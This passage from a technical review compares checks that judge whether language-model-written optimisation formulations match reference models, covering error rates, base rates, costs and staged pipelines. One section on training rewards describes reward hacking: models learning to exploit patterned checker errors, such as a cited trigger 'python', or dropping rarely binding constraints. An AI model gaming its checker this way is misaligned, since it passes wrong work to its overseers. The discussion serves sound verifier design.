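The choice and labelling of pairs also favour the new methods. Robbins and colleagues included cases that a check on one data set can miss, and they labelled the pairs by the definition that FLARE tests. If the two pairs with decimal digits counted as equivalent, as they do in EquivaFormulation, value comparison would falsely accept five of ten invalid pairs, and FLARE and FLARE-NL would each falsely reject two valid pairs.

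### Six checks on 2,178 easier pairs

Robbins and colleagues left out graph methods because they had done badly on non-trivial rewritings in earlier tests. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal included a graph method when they compared their own checker, SOVER, with five others on EquivaFormulation.

| Check | Wrongly accepted, of 729 | Wrongly rejected, of 1,449 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOVER | 2 (0.3%) | 3 (0.2%) | 7.07 |
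| EquivaMap | 54 (7.4%) | 189 (13.0%) | 2.60 |
| Graph test | 11 (1.5%) | 798 (55.1%) | 1.01 |
| Language model, plain question | 4 (0.5%) | 1,017 (70.2%) | 1.17 |
| Gemini, reasoning step by step | 9 (1.2%) | 811 (56.0%) | 2.18 |
| Canonical accuracy | 0 (0%) | 1,125 (77.6%) | 7.04 |

The last four checks rarely accept a wrong model, but they also reject more than half of the correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little with the hardest rewriting, which replaces variables with linear combinations of new ones. Gemini accepted 6 of those 243 pairs with step-by-step reasoning and 1 with the plain question.

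EquivaMap's false-rejection rate is 12% in one study and 13% in the other, but its false-acceptance rate is 42% on FormulationBench and only 7% on EquivaFormulation. Most of the wrong models in EquivaFormulation describe an unrelated problem or have a different best plan, while five of the 12 in FormulationBench fail only on other data. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends as much on the wrong models in the test as on the check.

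### How far to trust an accepted model

The chance that an accepted model is correct also depends on how many candidates were correct to begin with. Let $\pi$ be that share, known as the base rate, and let $t$ be the share of correct candidates that the check accepts. The share of accepted models that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Suppose 55% of 1,000 candidates are correct, roughly the best score on Bench4Opt. At the FormulationBench rates, value comparison accepts 524 of the 550 correct candidates and about 262 of the 450 wrong ones, so 67% of accepted candidates are correct. With EquivaMap, 72% are correct.

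The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The last column is for a check that never rejects a correct model but accepts 22% of wrong ones, the highest rate consistent with FLARE-NL's perfect score on 12 invalid pairs.

| Candidates that are correct | Accepted models that are correct: value comparison | EquivaMap | Check with 22% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 33% |
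| 30% | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| 55% | 67% | 72% | 85% |
| 80% | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 94% | 95% | 98% |

Base rates do vary this much. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of up to 90 percentage points between the share of generated programs that return a feasible solution and the share that are correct. At that extreme, at most one in ten of the programs that return a solution is correct. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher accuracy on robust optimisation, which looks for plans that stay feasible over a range of possible data. Three experts audited 128 rewritten models and found errors in 8 of the 64 written by an unaided language model and 1 of the 64 written by the system under test, so 88% and 98% were correct.

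When most candidates are correct, rejections are less reliable than acceptances. If 90% of candidates are correct, about half of the models that value comparison rejects would be correct, as would about 65% of those that EquivaMap rejects.

These figures assume that the FormulationBench error rates apply to the user's own candidates. If value comparison wrongly accepts 24% of incorrect models, as Li and Hai measured on planted errors, instead of 58%, then 83% of the models it accepts are correct at a base rate of 55%. For EquivaMap, the share of accepted models that are correct rises from 72% to 93% when its rates are taken from the easier data set. Users who need a reliable figure should label a sample of their own candidates and measure the error rates on it.

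### Time and price

The table scales the measurements by Robbins and colleagues to 10,000 pairs checked one after another. The prices cover only language model use, at standard rates.

| Check | Seconds per pair | Dollars per pair | Time for 10,000 pairs | Dollars for 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value comparison | 2.1 | none | 5.8 hours | none |
| EquivaMap | 6.1 | 0.026 | 17 hours | 260 |
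| FLARE-NL | 13.9 | 0.048 | 39 hours | 480 |
| FLARE | 410.6 | 1.18 | 48 days | 11,800 |

Running many pairs at once reduces the total time but not the total cost. FLARE's cost per pair depends on how hard the proof is. The standard deviation was $1.22 and the most expensive pair cost $8.02, so the average over 54 pairs gives only a rough estimate of about $8,600 to $15,000 for 10,000 similar pairs. The eight pairs from practical problems such as air traffic cost $2.65 each on average, so 10,000 pairs like them would cost about $26,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro reduced the average cost to $0.127 per pair, but it took more than three times as long and proved fewer of the valid pairs.

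Value comparison is fast here because the instances are small. Wang and colleagues measured an hour per check on easy library instances. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take 417 days, compared with 48 days for FLARE. By contrast, a proof that covers all data does not become harder as the user's data set grows.

### Which error matters for which use

**Benchmark scoring.** If a share $\pi$ of candidates is correct, and a checker passes a share $t$ of the correct candidates and $f$ of the incorrect ones, the benchmark score is $\pi t + (1 - \pi) f$. When 55% of candidates are correct, the score would be 79% with value comparison and 67% with EquivaMap. Differences between language models are multiplied by $t - f$, so a 10-point lead would appear as 3.7 points under value comparison. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every language model, the ranking stays correct, and subtracting $f$ from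 each score and dividing by $t - f$ gives the true share. The ranking can change when one language model reformulates more than another. For example, a language model that gets 65% of problems right, but writes a third of its correct answers in an unusual form that a graph matcher rejects, would score 43% and rank below one that gets 60% right in the reference's own form.

When an equivalence check supplies the training reward, a correct attempt earns the reward with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so correct attempts earn $t - f$ more on average. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how this gap affects learning. They found that the language model improves if the gap is positive, though more slowly when the gap is smaller. It makes no progress if the gap is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if the gap is negative. At the FormulationBench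 rates the gap is 0.37 for value comparison and 0.46 for EquivaMap, so by this standard either check would work as a training reward.

But that model assumes random errors, and a language model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that such patterns matter more than the error rate. In one experiment they cite, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. If a checker compares optimal values on only one data set, a language model could similarly learn to leave out constraints that rarely affect the optimum. Even when errors are random, false acceptances do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues with a gap of 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0%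 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% with a perfect checker.

Training therefore needs a check with few false acceptances, and a second check can then recover some of the correct attempts that the first rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this arrangement for mathematics, with a small language model rechecking answers that a fast rule-based checker rejects. For optimisation models, a graph matcher could be the first check. The second check must be hard to exploit, because each recheck is another chance for a wrong attempt to be accepted.

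When a search prunes candidate formulations, false rejections matter more in the early stages, because the search can remove a wrong candidate later but cannot recover a good one it has discarded. Li and Hai's solver-based tests suit early pruning because they flagged no correct models and still detected 56.1% of what the researchers class as core formulation errors. The final choice needs a stricter check, because a model that lacks some constraints may solve faster, and a search for speed would then rank it higher.

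**Release into operation.** If a wrong model in operation costs 5,000 dollars and an expert review costs 100, the review is worthwhile when more than 2% of accepted models are wrong. At a base rate of 55% correct models, staying below 2% without a review requires a false-acceptance rate of at most 2.5%, even if the check never rejects a correct model. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would require a test on 119 independent invalid pairs with no false acceptances, and FLARE-NL's test had only 12 such pairs. A model that will go into operation therefore needs a proof or an expert review.

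### Combining the checks

A cheap check can reduce the number of pairs that need an expensive one. Suppose 55% of 10,000 candidates are correct, and FLARE-NL screens out the incorrect ones without error before FLARE certifies the rest. The screen costs 480 dollars and the proofs 6,490, for a total of 6,970, compared with 11,800 for proofs alone. The screen saves money as long as fewer than 96% of the candidates are correct.

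A safer arrangement lets each check decide only the cases for which it has conclusive evidence:

1. Solve both models on several well-chosen data sets, and translate the candidate's best plan into the reference's variables. Reject the candidate if the plan breaks a constraint or misses the optimum.
2. Try to prove the remaining candidates equivalent, and accept those with a certificate.
3. Send the rest to an expert.

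This scheme does not treat passing the tests as grounds for accepting a formulation, or a missing proof as grounds for rejecting one. A counterexample used to reject a formulation also has to fit the user's definition of equivalence, or the tests could reject sound symmetry breaking.

To estimate the cost, assume again that 55% of the candidates are correct. The tests cost 0.03 dollars per candidate and catch 60% of the wrong ones. They never reject a correct one, because the variable maps are right. FLARE costs 1.18 dollars and certifies 90% of the correct candidates and none of the wrong ones. An expert costs 100 dollars per review and makes no mistakes.

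| Stage | Correct candidates entering | Wrong candidates entering | Outcome | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,500 | 4,500 | rejects 2,700 | 300 |
| Proof | 5,500 | 1,800 | accepts 4,950 | 8,614 |
| Expert | 550 | 1,800 | decides 2,350 | 235,000 |

The total is about 244,000 dollars, or 24.39 per candidate, compared with 100 per candidate if the expert reviews everything. In general, let $d$ be the share of wrong candidates that the tests expose and $k$ the share of correct ones that the prover certifies. With prices $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for the three stages, the expected cost per candidate is

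$$c_1 + \bigl[1 - (1-\pi)d\bigr]c_2 + \bigl[\pi(1-k) + (1-\pi)(1-d)\bigr]c_3.$$

Expert reviews account for nearly all the cost, and most of them concern wrong candidates that the tests missed. FLARE cannot help with these because it can only prove candidates right. Better test data would therefore save more than a better prover. Tests that expose 90% of the wrong candidates would reduce the cost per candidate to 10.73 dollars, while a perfect prover would reduce it to 18.89.

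Some undecided pairs may only need more time, and the reasons that Zhu and Xu record for each undecided entry would identify them.

A language-model judge could also replace the expert in the third stage, but its verdicts would be less reliable there than on the original candidates. If the judge accepted 5% of incorrect models and rejected 5% of correct ones, 96% of the models it accepted from all 10,000 candidates would be correct. In the third stage, where only 23% of the candidates are correct, 85% of the models it accepted would be correct. In practice this share would probably be even lower, because the remaining wrong candidates are the ones the tests could not expose.

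If the judge were used for the third stage, the whole process would cost about 9,000 dollars. It would release 90 wrong models among roughly 5,560, or 1.6%, which is below the 2% limit. But all 90 are among the 613 models that the judge accepted. Reviewing those 613 would cost about 61,000 dollars and prevent losses of 450,000 dollars. The 2% limit should therefore apply separately to the models with a certificate, which can go straight into operation, and to those accepted only by the judge, which still need a review.
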